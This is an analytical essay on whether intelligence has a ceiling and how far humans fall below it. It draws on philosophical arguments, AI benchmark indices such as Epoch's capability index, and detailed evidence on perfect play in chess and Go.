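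Others doubt that people are universal in this sense. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which can climb mountains and swim lakes but would not last long on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet grants that people become more general by pooling their efforts or using tools, but thinks they still fall well short of universality.

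Deutsch has an easy answer to the route example, since anyone who does badly at it can learn the rule and apply it with a pencil. The gap in his argument is that being able to follow any explanation doesn't make someone able to think of it. Two minds with the same speed and memory could differ enormously in which ideas they try first, so one could solve a hard problem in an afternoon while the other never solves it.

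Even if Deutsch is right that only speed and memory can differ, those differences can be large enough to matter. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before it moves. A person with the program's instructions and enough paper could follow the same steps to the same move, but at one minute per position, without stopping, this would take 19 years. The person and the program have the same ability in Deutsch's sense, but the person could not finish a game within normal time limits.

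Memory and reading speed have a similar effect. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. If the full explanation of some disease took ten billion words, that person could understand any page of it but would die long before finishing it. Deutsch might answer that somebody will usually find a shorter explanation, as has often happened in physics, but there is no guarantee that one always exists.

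So Deutsch's argument, if it works, rules out truths that machines could grasp but people never could, however long they had. It still allows machines to be far ahead on any problem with a deadline. It also gives no reason to think that people are near a ceiling, and Deutsch expects them to keep finding better explanations indefinitely.

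## Whether ability has one scale that could have a top

Arguments about how near people are to a ceiling usually assume that ability can be higher or lower. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this because they see intelligence as a collection of different abilities with no overall order. If they are right, there is no single most intelligent possible mind, just as there is no single best possible vehicle, since the best one depends on whether you want to cross a desert or an ocean.

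### Many abilities and no ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman ability at some of them with mistakes that few people would make. Measuring intelligence with one number requires listing the tasks, weighting them and combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary. One formula might rate a system at 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different score. On their account, intelligence therefore has no well-defined maximum or point three-quarters of the way to it.

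The weights can matter when two systems are close. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its overall index of AI models in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 started with 66 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 61. Four days later the company dropped a test that had become too easy and added some new ones, which changed the scores to 57 and 55. Three days after that it added two more tests, which left both models at 53.

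In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He notes that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He adds that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit, as speed and temperature do, and asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" But he grants that squirrels beat people at one kind of memory and calculators beat them at arithmetic, so people are not the limit on those dimensions. A limit can also be far beyond human ability, as the speed of light is about 24 million times that of the fastest sprinter.

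Kelly's better argument is that designers face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. That is plausible if the two have the same resources. With more resources or a better design, a generalist can beat older specialists. An ordinary laptop, which can also edit video, now plays better chess than Deep Blue, the purpose-built machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

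Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this family of views pluralism. One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. In a forest, where obstacles get in the way, steering by landmarks works much better. Each method may be the best possible in its own surroundings, so ability could have a ceiling in every setting but none overall. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism taken this far counts every successful way of coping with an environment as intelligence, so nearly everything alive is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

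The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a narrower objection in his contribution to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker accepts that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that psychologists can summarise this pattern in a single number, called g. He compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower" in comic books. Engineers can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but they do it with separate technologies, not by increasing a single quality called superpower.

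### Supersized machines

On April Fool's Day, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, offered seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The second proof is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning. It could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". People who predict supersized machines never say which they mean, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. (A footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".)

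The joke makes the same point as Carlsmith's example of the mansion and the shack, since a container ship is larger than a person on any measure anyone would care about. Suppose a person scores 3 and 5 out of 10 on two tests and a machine scores 6 and 9. The machine has the higher overall score however you weight the tests. If the machine scores 9 and 4, it still has the higher overall score whenever the first test counts for more than a seventh of the total weight. So one mind can be more able than another even if no one agrees on a single scale.

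Whether machines will resemble the ship or the lamp post is a question of fact. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds are built differently from machines. That is a reasonable prediction, but it could turn out to be false, so it isn't meaningless.

Aaronson makes a similar reply to Pinker. A sceptic in the 19th century could have mocked the idea of one device that plays music, keeps a calendar, sends messages and does difficult sums, since these abilities have nothing obvious in common. The sceptic would have been right that each was hard to achieve, but wrong that nobody could combine them. The example shows that the lack of an obvious common ingredient is weak evidence against a machine that does everything, though it doesn't prove that intelligence is one thing.

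The satire shows that it can make sense to call one thing larger than another, but not that there is a single largest possible thing. With a fixed amount of steel, the longest possible ship and the widest possible ship would be different ships. The best possible minds might likewise form a frontier, where getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. People could still be far inside that frontier, with room to improve at everything at once. So we can ask how much people could improve without assuming a single top, as long as we specify the tasks.

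### How the choice of numbers makes or removes a ceiling

A single well-defined ability can appear to have a ceiling on one scale and none on another. Similarly, the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which, stops at 10 because that is the number chosen for diamond, the hardest of them. Equal steps on the scale can also represent very different increases in hardness. According to an essay on the website Notes from the Circus, corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

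Ord gives an example in which the choice of scale decides whether progress seems to be infinite. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If a system improves until it never fails, that time goes to infinity. Its reliability, the percentage of tasks it gets right, merely reaches 100%. For a system that attempts one task after another, the average number of tasks per failure is 1/(1 − r), where r is the proportion it gets right:

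| Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure | Chance of 1,000 correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | almost none |
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% |

METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, behaves somewhat like the middle column. Ord writes that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

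*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) had used the same formula for chess. Suppose a program's ability I is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play, and rises steadily until it reaches 1 on some date. If the same ability is reported as 1/(1 − I), the score is 2 when I is 0.5, 10 when I is 0.9 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it becomes infinite on the final day. The program plays the same moves in both cases. The conversion also works in reverse. If x is a score on the unlimited scale, 1 − 1/x never exceeds 1, so ability can also be given a ceiling by changing the scale.

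Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because adding 0.001 to I seems to make a program only slightly more intelligent, whatever its starting score. The last column of the table suggests that the importance of such a small gain depends on how the program is used. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is barely noticeable to someone who needs one task done, but for someone who needs a thousand done in a row, it raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. Hutter allows for something similar when he says that a tiny advantage might decide which of two competing agents survives.

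Neither conversion changes the order of the players. A program that plays perfect chess scores 1 on one scale and infinity on the other, and nobody can beat it in either case. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect whether a best possible performance exists, but it does affect whether progress appears to be levelling off. A practical ceiling also depends on the scale, because "almost no difference to results" means little unless we specify which results.

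### A test that is running out

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 article on the French business site Journal du Net, lists 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement of the model. All three models used tools, which may account for some of the gain since 2025.

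That score can rise by at most another 25.8 points, however much ability improves, and by less if some of the official answers are wrong. Progress on the exam will therefore slow down soon, but the slowdown will be little evidence of a ceiling on ability. If each year of progress multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by four, a line of models that started at 8% on a test would score 26%, 58%, 85%, 96% and 99% in the following years. The yearly gains would grow to more than 30 points and then shrink to about 3, although the odds improved by the same factor every year.

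Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that tests of AI tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models get close to the score ceiling.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to follow models for longer than any one test can. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

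expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with a test in place of the opponent.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the scores, since none of them is known in advance. In a simplified example, two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the difficulty of the easier one is set at 100. Model X scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is also 100. Model Y scores 90% on it, so its capability is 122. Y scores only 20% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty must be about 136. Model Z scores 60% on the harder test, so its capability is 140. X and Z have never taken the same test, but Y's results on both tests place Z 40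 points ahead of X. Each new test can extend the scale upwards in this way, as long as some models score in the middle of both the old test and the new one.

The numbers are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI put the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. A week later OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had caught up with Fable 5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The record rose by 13 points in the five months from June to November. That is close to a full year's rise at the earlier rate, which Epoch AI estimated in September at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

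A one-point rise on the index changes scores more on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. The formula predicts that a model at 169 would score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and 87% on WeirdML, while one at 174 would score 99.8% and 91%. Like Hutter's 1/(1 − I), the index stretches out the region near the maximum score, and a perfect score would correspond to infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by treating any score above 99.9% as 99.9%.

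### What a rising index shows

The rise is good evidence that AI models had not reached a ceiling on these tests by late 2026. Newer models were solving problems that older ones failed, and the pace of improvement had not slowed. The rise is much weaker evidence about how far the improvement can go. The formula doesn't identify the best possible performance, so a capability of 174 could be just below a limit or far below one. The index also doesn't measure the room for improvement beyond the best people unless someone works out where they would fall on it.

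A single index doesn't refute the pluralists either. Under its formula, a more capable model should do better on every test, and any exception counts as noise. Some exceptions are large. In Journal du Net's comparison, Fable 5.1 led by about eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-6 Astra led by ten on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes. Scores on different tests may rise together because intelligence is one thing, or because developers use more computing power and data to improve many separate skills at once. An index can be useful for tracking progress in either case. In its own summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt.

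A flat index would also be hard to interpret. If one question in ten on every test had a wrong official answer, even a perfect model would score about 90%, and under the formula, the shortfall would count as a limit on the model's capability. The index also depends on people continuing to write harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that nearly maxed out every test would get no rating. This is less of a problem in two-player games, because whenever one player improves, the other faces a harder test.

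## How far chess play is from perfect

Chess has a definite best result and the longest record of machines catching up with people at a difficult task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the record in 1957, when the first complete chess program had a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's. (The figure comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source.) IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match isn't enough to tell which player was stronger overall. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. On this estimate, machines took about 49 years to get from beginner to better than the best person.

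Chess engines kept improving, and the top engine on the Swedish list reached a rating of 3558 by July 2020. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. In December 2026 Carlsen was at 2804 and the only player above 2800, the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg reported in *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026).

### Two pools of ratings

In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points, the most on the fast-games list kept by CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess engines. That is 988 more than Carlsen has, but the two ratings are on different scales. Each list has its own zero point and, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out, its own unit. People and engines play hardly any official games against each other that could link the lists. *Giraffe*, a 2015 paper on a self-taught chess program, noted this, and people have had little reason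 to arrange such games since.

Ratings for the same engine also differ between lists. In February 2026, Stockfish 18 had 4103 points on CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*, by Banks, gives it 3827 points on a list for a related variant in August. The 276-point difference doesn't mean Stockfish got worse, because the program was the same.

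A gap of 750 points between the best engine and the best person is a fairly cautious guess. It is about the difference between the Swedish list's 3558 and Carlsen's 2804. The Elo formula then gives the engine an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−750/400)) = 1/(1 + 0.0133) ≈ 0.987

or 98.7%. If the person never won, that would mean about 97 losses and 3 draws in 100 games. With a gap of 988 points the engine would score 99.7%. The doubt about the scales is therefore large in points but small in results, since the best person would nearly always lose in either case.

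### Why draws squeeze the top of the scale

Now suppose that chess is a draw and that a perfect player takes on the best engine. The engine errs so rarely that the perfect player wins only 2 games in 100 and draws the other 98. That is a score of 51%, and running the formula backwards gives a rating gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49) ≈ 7 points.

Seven points is less than a strong human player can lose in a bad weekend, but here it would be the entire distance between the best engine and perfection. The same calculation works for any pair of players in which the weaker one never wins:

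| Games drawn | Stronger player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 51% | 7 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 20% | 90% | 382 |
| 2% | 99% | 798 |

A player who can draw half the games will never be rated more than 191 points below the opponent on these results, however strong the opponent is. If perfect play leads to a draw, an engine holds that draw more often as it improves, so less room remains above it on the rating scale.

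Draws do less to limit rating leads in games where they are rare. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself several games, was less than 700 rating points ahead of the best people at chess but more than 1,500 ahead at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess (Regan, 2017, *Truth From Zero?*). Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who designs statistical tests for cheating at chess, puts the difference down to draws. So the smaller lead in chess doesn't show that people are closer to perfect at it than at shogi.

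The rating scale would be more useful if it marked perfect play, but nobody has a perfect chess player to rate. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses such a mark for Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board. A program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so the paper sets its rating at zero, and every other player's rating shows how far that player is below perfection.

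### Signs that the best play is close to perfect

Most of the evidence comes from draws, and correspondence chess is the clearest example. The 33rd world championship final began in November 2022 with 17 players and finished in August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were drawn, and the other ten were wins only because a former champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. The next final began in December 2024 with 15 players. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, in a report of the same title).

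Together that makes about 183 games with no wins at the board. Even if one game in 60 produced a winner on average, a run that long would happen only about one time in twenty. The second final may still produce some wins, since players can agree to a dull draw early and an attempt to win takes longer.

High draw rates have misled people before, though. In the 1984–85 world championship match, Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov drew 40 of their 48 games, yet both were hundreds of rating points below today's engines. The correspondence results are better evidence because the players have so much time and such strong engines, but the results could still reflect a shared blind spot.

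*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports thousands of games that AlphaZero played against itself in standard chess and several variants, first at one second a move and then at one minute. In a variant that allows players to capture their own pieces, White scored 52.6% at the faster speed and 50.8% at the slower one, so moving first was worth about 18 rating points at one second a move and 6 at one minute. If White could force a win, White's score should eventually have risen with better play. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the starting position is a draw, as most experts believe it is in standard chess.

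Perfect play is already available for the end of the game. An endgame tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces, along with its correct result. Programmers build it backwards, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the side to move. They then mark a position as won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. They repeat this second step until they can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnichev did this for all positions with up to seven pieces, using a supercomputer at Moscow State University.

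An engine with these tables can't make a mistake once seven pieces are left, and strong engines often reach that point. In the final of the 27th Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ended in January 2025, 34% of the games stopped because a tablebase already had the result, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

The tables also show that engines do less well without them. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and Regan wrote in 2017 that no program of the time would find many of those moves by itself. Such positions are rare in real games, but tabulated positions are the only ones where anyone can compare an engine with perfect play. Nobody knows how many similar wins engines miss with 20 pieces on the board.

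### Estimates of the rating of perfect play

AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of "no particular upper bound to chess performance". No player can get better results than perfect play allows, but the rating of perfect play was unknown. Shannon's figures of 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves a game give a very loose limit. Someone who moves at random will play a perfect game about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts, and will at least draw that game if chess is a draw under perfect play. By the Elo formula, perfect play is then at most about 24,000 points above random play. This proves that the rating scale has a top, but the limit is too loose to show where it is.

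Regan has tried to do better in two ways. He compared players' ratings with the average size of their errors, as judged by an engine, and extended the line to zero error. In 2017 he also assumed that a champion program, with a little randomness added so that nobody could prepare a trap for it, would score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. Stockfish then had a rating of 3226 on the TCEC list. A score of 15% corresponds to a gap of 301 points and a score of 10% to a gap of 382, so if he was right, no player could be rated above about 3530 to 3610. Regan's published figure was 3500 or 3600.

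Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on the CCRL list, which is above that number. But Regan was using the TCEC scale, and in 2017 CCRL already rated the same engines nearly 200 points higher. If the gap between the lists has stayed about the same, Stockfish is now close to the top of Regan's range and has not clearly passed it.

Regan has also raised the estimate. The University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) give a range of 3500 to 4000. They define a strategy as "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent, and suggest that the best engines plausibly meet this standard. If Stockfish 17 does, perfect play can be no more than about 200 points above it. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that Stockfish could draw half its games against a perfect player, which nobody can test.

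The error method uses data, but its estimates vary widely. One measure of error puts perfect play at a rating of 3193, far below the ratings of top engines on the engine lists. Another measure, based on how often players choose the move the engine ranks first, puts it above 5000. Regan objects that perfect play can't require full agreement with the engine, because good engines agree with one another only about 75% of the time. He says the estimates differ mainly because the engine used to evaluate the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 in the mode he uses, so it can't reliably measure stronger players. These estimates are compatible with engines being nearly perfect, but they add little to the evidence from draws.

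In the comments on Regan's 2017 post, Peter Gerdes objected that perfect play is not the same as winning as often as possible, so two perfect players could have very different ratings. Regan replied that his limit covers every possible strategy, including those best at provoking errors.

### What extra thinking time buys

Extra thinking time still improves people's play a great deal, though it should make less and less difference as play approaches perfection. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman compared how one engine, playing without a rook, did against people in blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move) and in classical chess (90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move). In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), he estimates that people play about 600 rating points better at the classical speed, and says the usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500. Over 60 moves, the two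 speeds allow 5 minutes and 120 minutes, a difference of a little over four and a half doublings. Each doubling of a person's time therefore adds about 130 points on Kaufman's figure and 110 on the usual one.

The gain may be larger when time is very short. In a later series of blitz games, Kaufman found that the engine's results were over 100 points worse when people had an extra second per move on top of 3 minutes. Over a 70-move game, the extra time is only about half a doubling, so the rate would be more than 200 points per doubling. However, most people played the slower games after practising at the faster speed, so some of that gain came from experience.

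Engines gain less from each doubling of thinking time as they get more of it, but part of this is the squeeze described above. Suppose an engine plays a copy of itself that has half as much time. At a fast speed it wins 12 games in 100, loses 2 and draws the rest, for a lead of 35 rating points. At a much slower speed it wins 6 and loses 1, for a lead of only 17. The rating gain has halved, but in both cases the engine with more time wins six games for every one it loses.

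The computer-chess forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* discusses a rating that ignores draws for this reason. One contributor writes that the gains from extra time do not shrink on that scale and may even grow. A rating that counts draws is the right one for measuring results, and on that scale the gains from extra thinking time are shrinking. Wins and losses are more useful for judging whether the engine is still finding better moves.

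### Harder starting positions

Another way to reduce draws is to start from positions where one side is already in trouble. In two TCEC finals that ended in 2019, 81 of the 100 games were draws, while in the final of April 2026 only 36 were, going by the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The number fell because of the openings, which the organisers choose, and not because the engines had become more careless. A report carried by the African Chess Confederation explains that the engines had become so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Each engine gets a turn on the better side.

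*The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, describes a final in which the openings became more unbalanced as the match went on. After 70 games, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, had won five each. In the last 30, Stockfish won nine and Leela three. The engines did not change during the match, so there had been a difference between them that did not show in the results from the more balanced openings.

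Two perfect players who played the same position from both sides would get the same result for White both times, so each of these pairs would end level. Stockfish beat the engine Reckless 59–41 in the 2026 final. A single pair can add at most 2 points to that 18-point margin, so at least 9 of the 50 pairs did not end level, and in each of those at least one engine made a mistake that changed the result. Two of the world's strongest engines were therefore still some way from perfect, at least in positions they would not choose themselves.

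The gap between champion and challenger hasn't closed either. The loser has scored between 40 and 49.5 points in every TCEC final since 2018, according to earlier scores that Uri Blass lists in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum thread started by Uski (2026). Newer versions of engines also still beat older ones. In 3,000 fast games reported in Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 won 916 against Stockfish 15, lost 142 and drew 1,942, which is a lead of about 92 Elo points.

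### Giving away pieces

Engines can play people at a handicap, starting without a piece such as a knight. Nobody has proved that a player with an extra knight can always win, but hardly any expert doubts it. If that is right, the player with the extra knight must have made a mistake in any game they draw or lose, so these matches measure how far people are from perfect play without relying on ratings.

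Until 2024, no chess engine could reliably beat grandmasters when it started without a knight. Komodo Dragon had the best record at a fairly quick speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. Leela lost 7–3 to David Navara in March 2024, and its developers then trained a separate network for games it starts without a knight. By November it had scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against Aleksandr Lenderman at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, as the developers reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

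Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated 2687, played a match against the engine Leela Chess Zero, which started each game without one of its knights. He was then the strongest player on record to receive that handicap from an engine, according to the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. He lost 9½–4½. All six of his losses came in the ten blitz games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). He won one of the four slower games and drew the other three.

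With even more time, people could play Leela on equal terms. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, had an hour plus 30 seconds a move and beat it 4½–3½ over eight games, though he won only two of them. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese report on the match, he settled for draws by repetition when he had a winning position in the fourth game and extra material in the sixth and seventh.

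Leela then played with larger handicaps. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 in 2025 with an extra knight. He lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook, and with an extra queen he drew a match of games lasting a minute or two. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) covers all three matches. From February to December 2025, Leela played 59 blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing 9.

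On 29 November 2025, a group of players in Jerusalem played Leela at classical speed, with Leela starting each game without a rook. Their average rating was 2166, well below grandmaster level, though many were juniors who were probably underrated. Leela spent only seconds on most moves and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card, but it won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman estimates that at this speed a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score evenly against Leela with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

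*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, March 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. The project offered $300 to the first strong player with a winning score over 30 blitz games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14. Leela won more than 86% of the points in the first 300 or so games, which were played at slightly faster speeds. On 21 March, the project opened a challenge in which Leela starts without both knights, which Kaufman considers a slightly larger handicap.

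Kaufman runs these matches, so he isn't a neutral reporter, but the games are public. The results are harder to interpret for Leela than for people. Leela went from losing to Navara to beating Lenderman decisively within a year, mostly because its developers trained it for lopsided games. It got better at keeping the position complicated until a person slips, which is a real skill but wouldn't help against a perfect opponent, who would never slip. The matches therefore show that engines had much more to learn about beating people, but they don't establish how much engines have left to learn about chess.

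### How far people were from the ceiling

Human play is clearly far from perfect. The grandmasters from the world's top 50 won only 9 of 59 blitz games with an extra rook, so they almost certainly failed to convert a forced win in the other 50. Blitz exaggerates the weakness of human play, but Benjamin won only two of eight games with an extra knight and an hour for each game.

The ceiling on chess play is also real. The two earlier calculations can be compared by scoring each player over 100 games against the best engine. The best person would score about 1 point, another copy of the engine would score 50, and a perfect player who won 2 games and drew the rest would score 51. The perfect player's score depends on a guess about how often the engine errs. If it errs five times as often as that, the perfect player would score 55, about 5 points more than the engine and about 54 points more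 than the best person.

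## How far Go play is from perfect

Skill at the highest level is easier to measure in Go than in chess because draws don't hide the difference between two players. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black goes first, so White normally gets about seven points as compensation, including a half point that rules out a tie.

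### Perfect play on small boards

Go, like chess, has a best possible result, but computers have found it only for very small boards. On a board of 5 × 5 points, Black can capture everything and win by 25. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved this in about a minute and a half on a machine running 192 threads. The largest boards they solved have 30 points. Black wins by 8 on 3 × 10 and by 4 on 5 × 6. Solving the 5 × 6 board took the same machine nearly 19 hours.

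The result can depend on which rule is used to stop a game from repeating forever, and Go has several. Under one of them, Black captures everything on a 4 × 7 board and wins by 28 points. Under a stricter one, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, Black wins by only 12.

The work needed to solve Go grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke expect the 6 × 6 board to take about 50 days or more. The full board, which has 361 points, remains unsolved. Even if the work grew tenfold only every three points, solving the full board would take about 10¹¹⁰ times as much work as solving the 5 × 6 board.

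### Measuring with stones

The weaker of two Go players can start with extra stones on the board, and the number that makes their games even measures the gap in skill. Among amateurs, one rank corresponds to one stone, according to Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*. Professional ranks are much closer together. *Professional Go handicaps* puts them about 35 points apart on a scale where one amateur rank is 100, so less than three stones separated the lowest of the nine professional ranks from the highest.

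The pieces that chess players give up as a handicap don't make an even scale, but stones come closer to one. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a personal website, uses a Go program's estimates to value each extra stone at 12 to 15 points. The first stone adds less, because Black would have moved first anyway, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values two stones at roughly 18 points. Together these figures give the following leads:

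| Handicap | Black's approximate lead at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 stones | 18 points |
| 3 stones | 30 to 33 points |
| 4 stones | 42 to 48 points |
| 6 stones | 66 to 78 points |
| 9 stones | 102 to 123 points |

Using handicaps to measure the distance to perfect play has the same drawback in Go as in chess. Once Black has enough extra stones to force a win, White can win only by setting problems that this particular opponent is likely to get wrong. In the 2019 forum thread *3 stones handicap against AI*, an amateur guessed that a program trained to do this could give more stones than a perfect player could: "maybe pros are 4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil." If so, a program could give professionals a large handicap and still be some way from perfect.

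### What professionals expected

Go players were asking how many handicap stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player, long before any program could beat them. A forum post by BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, quotes Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*. Wilcox wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above top professionals. He added that an unnamed professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game against God with fewer than four stones. That is hearsay, and the professional may have expected an even game at three stones but wanted a fourth for safety.

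BobMyers estimated that perfect play is about 4.5 stones stronger than professional play. The estimate assumes that in half of their games, professionals later find a clear win that the loser missed. A player who never missed those wins would score 75% instead of 50%, which BobMyers equated to a lead of about 1.5 stones. The estimate then triples that lead to reach perfect play, but the factor of three is a guess. Another contributor, who had watched a lot of televised commentary, doubted that losers miss clear wins so often and pointed out that the winner could usually have played better too.

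### From AlphaGo to KataGo

The first Go program appeared in 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than human beginners. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), an AI Impacts page, dates superhuman play to 2017, so programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. The early part of this record relies on informed guesses because the first programs seldom played in tournaments.

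AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. A newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Grace uses this result because three games against Ke Jie are weak evidence. Even if the May version would have won only 11% of games in a long series against him, AlphaGo Zero should have won about half. This assumes that Elo leads add up, so that a program 360 points ahead of another in direct play would also do about 360 points better against other opponents.

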